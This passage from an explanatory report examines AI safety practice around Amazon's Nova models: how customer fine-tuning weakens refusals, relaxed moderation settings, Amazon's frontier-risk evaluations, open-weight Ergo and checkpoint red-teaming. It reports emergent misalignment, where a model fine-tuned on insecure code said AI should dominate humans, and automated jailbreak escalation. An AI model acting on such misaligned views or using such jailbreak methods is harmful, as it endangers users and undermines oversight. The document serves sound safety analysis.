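AWS makes an exception for suspected child sexual abuse material, which it may store, review and report whichever model is involved.

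These changes address the complaint about sending data to Anthropic, but the term "zero data retention" overstates what Enterprise Frontier Safeguards offers because, as The Stack noted, customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Concern about US authorities may also remain, because AWS is an American company. Willing advised buyers to ask what happens to logs and safety alerts as well as prompts, who holds the encryption keys, and which countries' laws apply.

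Alerting the customer works well when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen login or an agent that breaks into a system nobody asked it to enter. It works less well when the customer is responsible for the misuse. OpenAI's design gives the company a limited signal that it can use to decide whether to act against an account. Anthropic's announcement describes alerts to the customer but doesn't explain what Anthropic itself would learn. Preventing misuse by customers therefore depends largely on which organizations Anthropic accepts. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, those it has accepted on Bedrock will have zero retention through December 31, 2026. After that, AWS plans to keep all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days, and customers will have the option to use their own storage and encryption keys.

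## How customer training changes a model's safety

Nova Forge subscribers change a model by training it, so Amazon's safety results for the original may not hold for their versions. Nova 2 Lite is the only second-generation Nova model that subscribers have a documented way to train. According to its model card, *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (AWS, 2025), it responded safely to more than 98 percent of about 6,400 prompts designed to produce harmful answers and to 95.8 percent of about 1,400 that invited biased ones. AWS warns that some of the card does not apply to customized versions.

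A safety test applies to the specific weights and filters that were tested. Training changes the weights, which can affect how often the model refuses harmful requests and what it can do when it doesn't refuse. AWS saw no indication that Nova 2 Lite makes information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats easier to get than internet searches, scientific articles and paid experts do. That finding can't cover chemistry that a customer teaches the model later. For example, the drug developer Nimbus trained Nova 2 Lite to better predict molecular properties. This is a legitimate use, but Amazon's tests of the original model could not have measured the added skill.

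### What each kind of training can change

Continued pre-training mostly changes what a model knows. The customer supplies a large body of documents, logs or code, and the model learns to predict that text. Amazon reviews its own training data to remove material that could cause unsafe behavior, according to its Frontier Model Safety Framework. The customer's data enters training after that review and may contain the kind of material Amazon removed. It also contains few, if any, examples of an assistant refusing a request.

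For supervised fine-tuning, customers typically supply thousands or tens of thousands of examples for each task, and in most business data the assistant always does what the user asks. A model trained on enough of these examples may become more compliant in general, even if none of them is harmful.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model learns whatever earns a high score. If the customer's software checks only whether a program passes its tests, the model gets no reward for refusing to write malware, and it may find unintended shortcuts. Forge lets customers run this scoring software on their own systems, so Amazon may not know what it rewards. Researchers have less evidence about how reinforcement fine-tuning affects safety than about how supervised fine-tuning does. The Olmo 3 variants trained only with reinforcement learning started from a base model that had never learned to refuse,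 so they don't show what happens to a finished model.

The starting checkpoint determines how much safety training the customer has to provide. AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning* divides Nova's development into four stages, and safety training comes only in the last. A customer who starts from an earlier checkpoint therefore has to train the model to refuse, instead of preserving the refusals already present in the final checkpoint.

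AWS advises customers who care only about their own task to fine-tune the final checkpoint without adding Amazon's data, so they train a safe model on data that may contain no safety examples. It advises customers who also want good general performance to start from an earlier checkpoint and mix in Amazon's data. That model learns to refuse only from the examples the customer includes.

### How harmless data weakens refusals

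Researchers showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that in some early experiments, the damage peaked after 100 examples.

Newer experiments show that the type of training data affects a model's safety. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on seven chat models that were trained on several harmless datasets and then tested for how often they complied with harmful requests. The experiments mainly used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Three public collections of general instructions and answers had the largest effects on compliance.

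| Training data | Runs in which refusals weakened | Median rise in compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, general instructions | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly, general instructions | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca, programming instructions | 15 of 21 | 15 points |

Compliance also rose in the other nine runs, by 2 to 10 points. Training on data for a single narrow task usually changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points.

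*RefusalGuard* (2026) found more damage from the same mathematics problems. LoRA training on GSM8K substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful data did. The two papers may disagree because they used different models and tests. A company with narrow technical data probably faces less risk than one training a general assistant, but it still needs to test its model's safety.

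In the seven-model comparison, full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, damaged safety more than LoRA did and left models complying with 41 to 84 percent of harmful requests. Forge offers both methods, and AWS recommends LoRA for customers who have little data or want a cheap, simple update.

Results also varied by chance. The researchers repeated each run with different random seeds, which control details of training such as the order of the examples. Compliance typically differed by 5 points between runs of the same model on the same data, and by as much as 26. A customer who retrains a model with identical data and settings therefore can't rely on the previous version's safety results.

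The weakened models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, since the researchers could detect harmfulness in the models' internal activity with a simple linear test even after refusals had declined. This fits the explanation in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that turns recognition of harm into a refusal. Other researchers blame a few unusual training examples or overly aggressive training settings. If the recognition survives, developers may be able to restore refusals without repeating all of the safety training. *RefusalGuard* tries to prevent the loss during fine-tuning by protecting the internal structure involved in refusals. In its GSM8K experiments, this preserved much more safety than standard LoRA, with competitive mathematics scores.

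These experiments used models whose weights researchers could obtain, and Nova's safeguards may withstand fine-tuning better or worse. The experiments also concern accidental loss of safeguards, but a customer can use fine-tuning to remove them deliberately.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning can also cause misbehavior that has little to do with refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites research by Betley and colleagues (2025), who found misalignment spreading far beyond the training task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20 percent of the model's answers were then misaligned, including harmful advice and statements that AI should dominate humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.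 The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training prompts so that users asked for flawed code for a security class.

The model apparently learned something about the intent behind the examples as well as how to write bad code. The experiment shows that a customer should test behavior outside the model's intended job. A programming benchmark would miss the problem, and a test that only counts refusals might miss it too. The experiment does not show that every customized coding model will become hostile, because a normal company codebase has far fewer flaws than this dataset.

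Inspecting the data may not be enough either. *Safety Offset Learning* also cites Cloud and colleagues (2025), who found that one model can pass behavioral traits to another through training data that seems unrelated to those traits. They did not observe this when the two models had different base models, so their finding gives little reason to expect it when a large model generates training data for a smaller one. But a customer who uses one variant of Nova 2 Lite to write training data for another could pass on an unwanted trait even after removing every harmful sentence.

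### How Amazon tries to preserve safety

Amazon's first protection is in the original model. The company says in its framework that it trains its models to resist malicious fine-tuning that could undermine their safety training. AWS also describes a "robust adaptation method" that limits changes to safety and fairness during customization. Amazon has not published how either technique works or how well Nova resists such fine-tuning. Early checkpoints also haven't had the safety training that the resistance training is meant to protect, so it may do little for customers who start from one.

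Forge subscribers also get a responsible AI toolkit of training data, safety benchmarks and runtime controls. Customers can mix the toolkit's training data with their own. In AWS's sample recipe for text training on Nova 2 Lite, half of the data comes from the customer and half from Amazon. The two categories labeled as responsible AI make up 1.5 percent of Amazon's half, or 0.75 percent of the total. The sample recipe for training with images and video on the same model has no responsible AI category. Other categories may contain some safety examples, and customers can change the proportions. The small share may be enough, but AWS has not published how much a model needs, especially one that starts without safety training.

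At Forge's launch, AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* stated that data mixing helps preserve a model's "safety benefits" along with its general skills. The evidence that it preserves general skills is good. AWS News' *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (2026) describes a test in which AWS trained Nova 2 Lite to classify customer comments, with and without Amazon's data. The Amazon retail team's results lacked this comparison.

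| Training data | Gain on the customer task (F1 score) | Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | n/a | 75% |
| Customer data only | 17 points | 47% |
| 75% customer data, 25% Amazon data | 12 points | 74% |

Mixing prevented nearly all of the loss in general knowledge, but the model scored about 5 points lower on the customer's task than it did without mixing. MMLU doesn't measure refusals, so a model could keep its general knowledge and still become more willing to help with harmful requests, as happened to many of the models trained on Alpaca.

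By default, a second system called an output model checks Nova's responses for harmful content. This runtime control is separate from the model's weights, so customer training can't erase it. That makes it the most dependable protection for a variant that has lost its refusals, but it still has gaps. AWS intends Nova's guardrails only for the 15 languages for which it has optimized the model, although Nova 2 Lite supports more than 200. Filters for recognizable types of harmful content may also miss a subtle security flaw in a program.

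According to *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, AWS may also use automatic classifiers to scan a custom model's inputs and outputs for harmful content and recurring violations. AWS can then ask the customer for an explanation and suspend access if the customer does not cooperate. No person reviews the content, and SageMaker does not store it. This protects privacy, but unlike with Claude Fable, AWS investigators have no conversation records of their own to examine.

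### Safeguards that approved customers can relax

Some businesses need content that Nova normally refuses to produce. A security company may want sample phishing emails for staff training, and a film company may want summaries of scripts with violent scenes or strong language. In October 2025, shortly before Forge launched, AWS began letting approved customers relax some of Nova's safeguards. Customers apply through their AWS account manager.

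The settings cover four categories:

- Safety: dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances.
- Sensitive content: profanity, nudity and bullying.
- Fairness: bias and cultural considerations.
- Security: cybercrime, malware and other malicious content.

Customers can relax these controls in only three combinations, listed in AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings*: security alone, the other three together, or all four. Under every option, Amazon keeps controls that prevent harm to children and protect privacy. Amazon gives these as examples of its fixed controls but has not published a complete list.

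Relaxing the settings changes both the model and the output filter. AWS's *Teaching models to forget* compares Nova 2 Lite's refusal rates before and after the change.

| Type of request | Refused by the standard model | Refused by the relaxed model |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts (written by testers to provoke harmful answers) | 98.1% | 47.0% |
| Security | 91.6% | 45.7% |
| Safety | 86.5% | 32.8% |
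| Sensitive content | 79.0% | 33.6% |
| Fairness | 51.8% | 23.8% |

The model's scores on instruction following, mathematics and programming fell by less than 2 points. AWS presents the drop in refusals as a reduction in unnecessary refusals, but the results don't show how many of the newly answered requests were legitimate. AWS also says the model behaves as before in categories the customer has not relaxed. The published results can't confirm this, because refusals fell in all four categories. The results also include no separate scores for the fixed child-safety and privacy controls.

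It is also unclear which models the settings cover. AWS tested the change on Nova 2 Lite, but its documentation lists the settings only for the first-generation Nova Lite and Nova Pro, through Bedrock in one US region. Amazon may have made private arrangements for Nova 2 Lite. AWS has not documented an offer for Nova 2 Pro or Omni.

AWS recommends that Forge customers who use these settings continue pre-training from a checkpoint with no safety training. It also suggests adjusting the share of responsible AI data to suit their needs. A customer who reduces that share would have a model with little refusal training and a more permissive filter. Much then depends on which customers Amazon approves, but Amazon has not published its criteria.

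### Who tests a finished Novella

AWS makes customers responsible for testing their applications from end to end with realistic data, and for deciding whether the results meet their own standards. The toolkit's benchmarks let them compare a Novella with the original Nova model, but AWS doesn't set a score that the Novella has to reach. When a customer moves a Novella to Bedrock, the service "validates" the model's files and imports them, according to AWS's *Import a SageMaker AI-trained Amazon Nova model*, but AWS doesn't describe this as a safety test.

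Amazon's framework doesn't make clear whether the company must test models that customers have trained further. Amazon promises to evaluate its frontier models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and to test deployed models again before any major update that could meaningfully improve those capabilities. Extensive training by a customer could have the same effect as such an update, but the framework covers models "developed by Amazon" and does not mention customers' variants. Amazon may test some Novellas privately, but its public documents don't require it to, and AWS's Service Terms allow it to access customized models only as needed to run the service or comply with the law.

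Customers will often need to repeat their safety tests. AWS's *Iterative Training* suggests planning for three to five rounds of training, each starting from the previous checkpoint. AWS includes red-team tests among its examples of good evaluation, but the measures it recommends tracking after each round concern accuracy, rewards and output quality. A customer who tracks only those measures could fail to notice that the model is gradually refusing fewer harmful requests. If a safety test reveals a problem, the customer can return to an earlier checkpoint and change the data or training settings.

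Customers who modify a model may also lose legal protection. AWS normally defends customers against claims that output from its generally available Nova models infringes someone's intellectual property, but its terms exclude infringement that would not have happened without the customer's modifications. They also exclude cases where the customer did not turn on available filters.

As with Nova's own checkpoints, customers do not receive a finished Novella's weights. They pay for "escrow" storage in accounts that AWS manages, and can use the weights for further training, evaluation or deployment on AWS. AWS states on its product page that custom models "stay in your own AWS account". This probably refers to the customer's control over access, since the files are stored elsewhere according to the technical documentation. AWS's terms prohibit extracting the weights, and Info-Tech Research Group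 found no export method in AWS's documentation.

Amazon can therefore keep its filters around a Novella, but not around copies of its open-weight model Ergo that customers run elsewhere.

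## How Amazon tests a model and decides to release it

Amazon sets out how it tests its most capable models in its Frontier Model Safety Framework, which it published in February 2025 for the AI Action Summit in Paris. The framework explains how Amazon plans to meet the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges from a 2024 summit in Seoul that the company had endorsed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave feedback while Amazon was writing the framework.

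Under the framework's central rule, Amazon can deploy a frontier model whose dangerous capabilities exceed certain limits only if Amazon concludes that the model has appropriate safeguards.

### Three thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Amazon calls these limits Critical Capability Thresholds and sets one in each of three areas.

| Area | A model crosses the threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Teach a non-expert, interactively and at an expert's level, to make and use such a weapon reliably |
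| Offensive cyber operations | Help a moderately skilled person find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate the work of turning them into attacks |
| Automated AI research and development | Take over from human researchers and fully automate the creation and release of frontier models that pose severe risks |

In the first two areas, the model must also give "material uplift", meaning substantially more help than people can already get from public research and tools such as internet search.

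The thresholds are high. A model could save a trained chemist months of work, or guide a beginner through half the steps of making a weapon, and still fall short of the first threshold. A model that did nine-tenths of a laboratory's AI research would fall short of the third. Amazon also does not define terms such as "material uplift" numerically, so testers have to use several kinds of evidence, not just a benchmark score, to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

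### From test results to a launch decision

The framework describes a sequence that starts with the model's abilities and then turns to its protections:

1. Testers run a maximal capability evaluation to find the most the model can do in each area. They combine automated benchmarks, attacks by expert red teams, and uplift studies.
2. If the model reaches a threshold, the testers report it to the senior vice president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and Amazon's lawyers.
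3. Amazon adds safety measures, such as filters, to stop users from drawing out the dangerous capability. It also adds security measures to stop outsiders from stealing the weights or disabling the filters. Senior leaders must approve the plan.
4. Testers run a safeguards evaluation to check whether the protections are adequate.
5. Senior leaders review the results and make a "go/no-go" decision. If the protections fall short, Amazon holds the model back until it has better ones.

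In one passage, Amazon promises both kinds of evaluation for every frontier model. Elsewhere, it describes testing the safeguards only after a model reaches a threshold. A model just below a threshold might therefore get a full test of its safeguards or none. Outside experts can advise at several points, but Amazon's executives decide whether to release a model, and nobody outside the company can block a launch.

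Amazon's framework does not define deployment, and its wording varies. The opening commitment and the testing duties refer to models that Amazon will "deploy". In the summary of the thresholds, however, a dangerous model will not be "publicly deployed" without protections, and the governance rules concern models that are "publicly released". This leaves it unclear which rules applied to Nova 2 Pro and Omni when Forge subscribers could use them but the general public could not. Amazon had to test both models before giving any subscriber access if a gated preview counts as deployment, but could have waited until general availability if only public release counts. Amazon did test both models for the Nova 2 launch, which fits the broader reading, but it has not said that the framework required this.

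Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year. Its evaluation of Nova 2 Lite, published in January 2026, still used the 2025 version.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Amazon's framework among twelve policies that AI developers have published, alongside those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Inclusion shows only that Amazon has published a policy, not how strict the policy is. Amazon also describes its red teaming in the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a disclosure program run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Amazon wrote the description itself and refers readers to its own framework and an evaluation of Nova Premier for details.

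### A first trial on Nova Premier

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi et al., 2025) reported the first detailed results under the framework, when Nova Premier was Amazon's most capable model. The paper concluded that the model was safe for public release, but some of its findings were uncomfortable.

Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, gave Premier 120 prompts on synthetic biology, microbiology and ways of delivering biological agents, and three experts scored each response. The model refused 17 percent of the prompts, partly deflected another 18 percent, and answered the other 78 directly. Experts had marked 44 of those 78 as ones it should definitely not answer. The study reported a 61 percent false-negative rate, meaning Premier answered most of the prompts it should have refused. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for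 completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold.

The cyber and research tests had a different problem, because Amazon's filters were active during at least some of them. In one hacking exercise, Premier planned an attack, but a filter stopped it from writing the final code. That is useful evidence about the filter, but a maximal capability evaluation is supposed to measure what the model can do without filters. METR also noticed active filters in some of the research tests, and recommended repeating certain tests with the safeguards off to make sure they weren't hiding what the model could do.

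### What Nova 2 Lite knows about weapons

Amazon tested Nova 2 Lite more extensively. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation that began with five text benchmarks on biology and chemistry. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests are multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. In ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench, a model must find mistakes in laboratory procedures, and in the Virology Capabilities Test it must solve problems in difficult virus experiments. Nova 2 Lite can reason at three levels of effort, and the researchers reported its best result on each test.

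| Benchmark | Nova Pro (first generation) | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-Bench | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |

Nova 2 Lite roughly matched Premier in biology and beat it in chemistry, although Amazon sells Lite as a much cheaper model for everyday work. Abilities that Amazon first evaluated in its flagship had reached its mass-market product within a year. On the virology test, Lite also scored above the 22.1 percent average of expert virologists who could search the internet, so low percentages in the table are not necessarily reassuring. The score doesn't make Lite a better virologist than the experts, since answering written questions is only part of running an experiment.

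The researchers also showed the model pictures of the structures of 105 chemicals, some dangerous and some safe, to test whether it could recognize them and decide what to answer. Lite's overall accuracy fell between those of the two older models, and it handled dangerous questions more safely than Premier did.

The CBRN threshold depends on how much a model helps a person, and benchmarks only measure what the model knows, so Amazon commissioned Nemesys to run a larger study with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys concluded that Nova 2 Lite stayed below the threshold overall and found no cause for concern about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. However, it found a "meaningful" uplift in the radiological area, where people who used the model did better on the scientific and technical parts of planning an attack. None of the benchmarks in the table focuses on radiological weapons, so Amazon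 could easily have missed this without the human study.

Amazon responded by extending its safety filters and monitoring related topics more closely. The process worked roughly as the framework intends, since an outside assessor found a weakness and Amazon acted even though the model had not crossed the threshold. But Krishna and colleagues report no second study with the new filters, so readers can't tell how much of the uplift remains.

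The researchers also give few details of the study itself. They call it both an uplift study and a red-teaming exercise, but an uplift study compares people who have the model with people who don't, while red-teamers try to make the model misbehave. They don't describe the tasks or report the size of the comparison groups, the size of the radiological effect, or whether the model's filters were on. The Premier study was much smaller but revealed more about what the model did.

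The finding seems to conflict with the model card, in which AWS reported no sign that Nova 2 Lite makes information about CBRN threats easier to get. The two could both be true, because a model can help someone organize an attack plan using facts that are already easy to find. But a customer who read only the card would think the model is safer than the study suggests.

### Can Nova 2 Lite hack?

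The cyber tests also started by measuring the model's knowledge. Nova 2 Lite scored above 85 percent on general benchmarks such as CyberMetric, which was about the same as or slightly better than Amazon's earlier flagship models.

Nova 2 Lite's practical skills lagged behind. Cybench contains 40 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a small system or decode a file to recover a hidden string. When testers guided it through the challenges in smaller steps, Nova 2 Lite improved on the first-generation Nova Pro by 7.5 percent. If that means percentage points, it solved three more of the 40 challenges. Most of the gains came on easy challenges.

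According to the model's records of its work, in one cryptography challenge it found that a number that should have been the product of two primes was itself prime. This made the encryption trivial to break, and the model wrote a program to decrypt the message. In another challenge, it correctly found a memory flaw in a program and worked out which value an attacker would need to change, but it got stuck there and never produced a working attack. It also did well at exploring websites for exposed files and hidden commands.

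Krishna and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the model's abilities "naturally align" with education and defense. A simpler explanation is that Nova 2 Lite wasn't good enough to write the harder exploits. Which explanation is right matters in Nova Forge, because customers can train the model in skills it lacks.

Amazon's security testers then moved to Hack The Box, a service that provides realistic practice networks. They connected the model to an agent with standard hacking tools and first let it work alone. Where it failed, they gave it more background. Finally, they had people work with it interactively to see whether it was a useful assistant. They used a separate agent to test whether the model could write malware that evades modern defenses.

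The testers found one improvement, a marginal one in cloud security that they describe as "within 10% of human baseline". They concluded that the model would not materially help moderately skilled attackers find and exploit new, high-value vulnerabilities. This is plausible given the weak Cybench results, but Krishna and colleagues do not report how many people took part or how many systems the model broke into, so outsiders have little to check the conclusion against. Amazon named outside assessors for the other two areas but not for the cyber tests.

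The wording of the cyber threshold changes between the framework and the evaluation, and even within the evaluation.

| Where the wording appears | Who receives the help | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | A moderately skilled person, for example with undergraduate-level knowledge of offensive cyber work | Find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them |
| Evaluation, definition of the threshold | A non-expert | Find and exploit high-value vulnerabilities |
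| Evaluation, conclusion of the human testing | Moderately skilled people | Find and exploit novel, high-value vulnerabilities |

Replacing the moderately skilled person with a non-expert makes the threshold harder to reach. A model that could turn a computer science graduate into a capable attacker, but was of little use to a beginner, would cross the framework's threshold and not the evaluation's. Leaving out "new" and "automate" makes the threshold easier to reach, since a model could then cross it by helping someone exploit a known flaw by hand.

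The changes probably made no difference for Nova 2 Lite, which seems to have been well below every version of the threshold. The final conclusion also refers to the right group of people. But the changes could matter a great deal for a stronger model close to the threshold.

### METR's review of AI research skills

Amazon used RE-Bench to test whether Nova 2 Lite could automate AI research. RE-Bench is a set of open-ended machine learning tasks that a model works on alone. Krishna and colleagues describe three of the tasks but give no scores.

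- The model had to repair a damaged part of a language model, using a smaller working model as a reference. It tried to copy the numbers across without checking that they would fit, and failed.
- It had to speed up a training program without changing the result. Its first attempts changed the result too much, but it found a valid solution by trial and error.
- It had to build a language model from a short list of permitted operations. It tried several designs but overlooked the need to train the model before submitting it.

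METR reviewed the results and agreed that Nova 2 Lite did not cross the research threshold. It relied mainly on transcripts of the RE-Bench runs and standard benchmark scores, both provided by Amazon. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out severe under-elicitation, where testers fail to draw out a model's real abilities. In addition, Amazon told METR the maximum time between the model's first internal use and its public deployment. This delay matters because a developer can use a model in its own research well before customers see it.

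METR's reliance on Amazon's results is a limitation, but probably not a serious one here. A model that builds a network but leaves it untrained is far from able to replace a research staff, and METR could see such mistakes in the transcripts. For a model near the threshold, a reviewer would need to run its own tests, because the result could depend on how hard the testers had tried.

Amazon's summary goes further than METR did, stating that external reviewers agree the model is "safe for public release" with its current protections. METR's published statement says only that Nova 2 Lite stays below one of the three thresholds, and doesn't assess weapons, hacking or the quality of Amazon's filters.

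Amazon also applies the results to its own custom version of Nova 2 Lite, which powers its browser-automation service, Nova Act. Krishna and colleagues call their evaluations "indicative" of that version too. They may be right, but they don't report testing it separately. Nova 2 Lite had trouble turning knowledge into action, so a version trained to operate websites is an obvious one to test again.

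### What Amazon published about Pro and Omni

Amazon's technical report for the Nova 2 launch in December 2025 covers Lite, Pro and Omni. According to its safety pages, Amazon tested each model in all three areas of the framework and tested Lite and Pro in more detail. Amazon shared the results for those two with outside assessors, including Nemesys and METR.

| Model | Status at launch | Outside assessors under the framework | Published results |
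|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | Generally available | Nemesys and METR | Verdicts at launch; scores and further details in January 2026 |
| Nova 2 Pro | Preview | Assessors including Nemesys and METR | Verdicts at launch |
| Nova 2 Omni | Preview | None named | Verdicts at launch |

The technical report names the benchmarks but gives no scores on them. It gives one verdict per area for "Nova 2" as a whole, so a reader can't tell whether Pro came closer to a threshold than Lite did. The verdict on CBRN weapons was provisional, since Amazon gave it "while we continue our assessments". It is therefore unclear whether Nemesys had finished its study of nearly 800 people, or whether the additional radiological filters were in place, when customers started using the models.

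The only scores for Pro and Omni on the safety pages measure how well the models recognize harmful text written by someone else. Amazon notes that this ability is "not directly related to model safety".

Lite's results are a poor substitute for results on Pro, because Pro was stronger in several areas that matter for the framework. On SWE-Bench Verified, where a model fixes real faults in software projects, Pro scored 61.5 percent and Lite 53.6 percent. With extra computing effort and Amazon's own tools, the scores rose to 70.0 and 64.5 percent. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Pro scored 41.3 percent and Lite 32.5 percent. Both skills are useful for hacking and for AI research, so Pro needed its own published evaluation. The difference doesn't imply that Pro was dangerous, because an 8-point lead at fixing software is far from what either threshold describes.

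Krishna and colleagues wrote in the Nova 2 Lite evaluation that Amazon would publish safety reports on other Nova models "as they are made generally available". A developer has some reason to wait until then, because the model may still change during a preview, which would make an early report out of date, and fewer people can misuse a model that only approved customers can reach.

However, preview customers get nothing from this promise while they are using the model. The promise also has no deadline, so if Amazon never finishes Pro and Omni, it will never have to produce the reports. Neither model appears to have reached general availability. Peter DeSantis, who leads AI at AWS, acknowledged in December 2026 that a year had passed since the last Nova release, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

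In the framework itself, Amazon makes a slightly different promise, which is to publish information about a model's safety evaluation "in connection with the launch", and does not limit this to generally available models. Amazon can reasonably claim to have kept that promise for Pro and Omni, because the few paragraphs of verdicts it published count as information, but they are not enough for a customer to judge the models independently.

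Amazon says that it carried out the tests, and it named outside organizations that could contradict it, so the missing details do not suggest that Amazon skipped the tests. But the confidentiality rule in AWS's standard preview terms would make it hard for anyone else to supply those details.

### Ergo and the limits of filters

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and is the first open-weight model Amazon has developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). In its announcement, Amazon (2026) calls Ergo a "frontier" model, so it should fall under the framework.

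Ergo is probably far more capable than Nova 2 Lite. Lite scored 53.6 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 72.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5. On Amazon's internal test of software engineering, Ergo scored 65.4 percent, compared with 55.3 percent for the newer GPT-5.5. Ergo also scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, though it was well behind both models on long projects and scientific tasks. Amazon's findings about Lite therefore can't replace an evaluation of Ergo.

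The announcement compares Ergo with 12 other models on 12 benchmarks in programming, science, machine learning and office work. None of the benchmarks measures knowledge of weapons, skill at hacking or how often a model refuses harmful requests, but some are indirectly relevant. For example, Ergo scored 24.5 on FrontierML, a machine learning benchmark, less than half as much as Opus 5.5, which suggests it is not close to automating AI research. The comparison doesn't show what Amazon tested under the framework before the release. Amazon published its detailed report on Nova 2 Lite the month after that model's launch, so one on Ergo may follow.

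The timing matters more for Ergo than it did for Lite. Amazon's framework does not address open weights, and several of its protections depend on Amazon running the model. Users who download the weights get the effects of Amazon's data review and refusal training, at least until someone fine-tunes the model, but they do not get Amazon's filters. The security measures that keep outsiders from accessing the weights serve no purpose once Amazon publishes them.

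Ergo's license requires users to follow an acceptable use policy, but it also lets them modify the model and pass it on, according to The Rundown AI. The policy gives Amazon legal grounds to object to misuse, but no technical means of stopping it on someone else's computers.

A safeguards evaluation that included Amazon's filters would therefore overstate how safe the downloaded model is. A more useful test would use the weights alone, as well as versions that testers had fine-tuned to stop refusing, and would have to come before release. When Nemesys found the radiological uplift in Nova 2 Lite, Amazon could add filters and watch for suspicious use because it ran the model for every customer. If a later study found the same weakness in Ergo, Amazon could take these steps only for customers who use the model through its own services.

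## Testing a model that is still changing

Safety evaluators, preview customers and the public may each get a different version of a model. For example, evaluators might test a checkpoint from March, while preview customers use one from April and the public gets one from June. A safety report on the March checkpoint would then describe a version that hardly anyone uses.

Giving evaluators more time can make this worse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model can change significantly during a 20-business-day test, so the tested version may differ too much from the one the developer releases.

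### What can change after a test

Even without further training, a model can behave differently in another product.

| What changes | Example | Results that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Another round of post-training | Potentially all of them |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | A new rule about medical questions | Refusal rates and other tests of behavior |
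| Tools | Permission to run code or browse the web | Tests of hacking, research and other tasks with many steps |
| Reasoning budget (how much the model can write while working out an answer) | A limit ten times higher | Capability scores, especially on hard problems |
| Filters | A looser check on answers | Tests of the whole product, but not of the model alone |

Extra computing effort and Amazon's own tools, for example, substantially raised Nova 2 Pro's score for fixing software faults.

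Developers can allow for such changes by testing a model under stronger conditions than customers will get. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities at the highest settings, with the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. A model that stays below a danger threshold in these tests will probably stay below it in a more limited product. OpenAI still treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to draw out more of its capabilities.

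### Testing successive Nova checkpoints

Amazon tested its Nova 2 models repeatedly while it was still training them. It worked with Chatterbox Labs, a company that makes automated safety-testing software and now belongs to Red Hat. *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, describes running the software after every major checkpoint. Chatterbox installed it inside Amazon's network, so Amazon did not have to send unfinished models to another company.

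The software starts with a fixed set of harmful prompts, which lets testers compare checkpoints. It then rewrites each prompt in increasingly forceful ways until the model gives a harmful answer or the software runs out of variations. It can also combine several jailbreak techniques in one prompt.

Amazon and Chatterbox staff analyzed the results together, but Chatterbox kept the test prompts secret from everyone at Amazon. The team training the model learned only how well the model performed overall and which general types of attack worked. Otherwise, Amazon could have trained the model to refuse those particular prompts without making it safer against others.

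Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, in *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, report three findings that matter for preview models:

- Safety did not improve steadily. The model became better at programming as training continued, but an intermediate checkpoint resisted attacks slightly better than a later one. One reason was that Amazon was also training the model not to refuse harmless requests.
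- Two recent versions had similar average results but different weaknesses. An attack that failed on one could work on the other.
- The automated judge that decided whether an answer was harmful needed updates as the model's answers changed. The team updated it to keep its accuracy above 95 percent.

The last finding complicates comparisons. If testers change the judge between two checkpoints, the attack success rate can change even if the model's behavior does not. They can avoid this by rescoring the old answers with the new judge.

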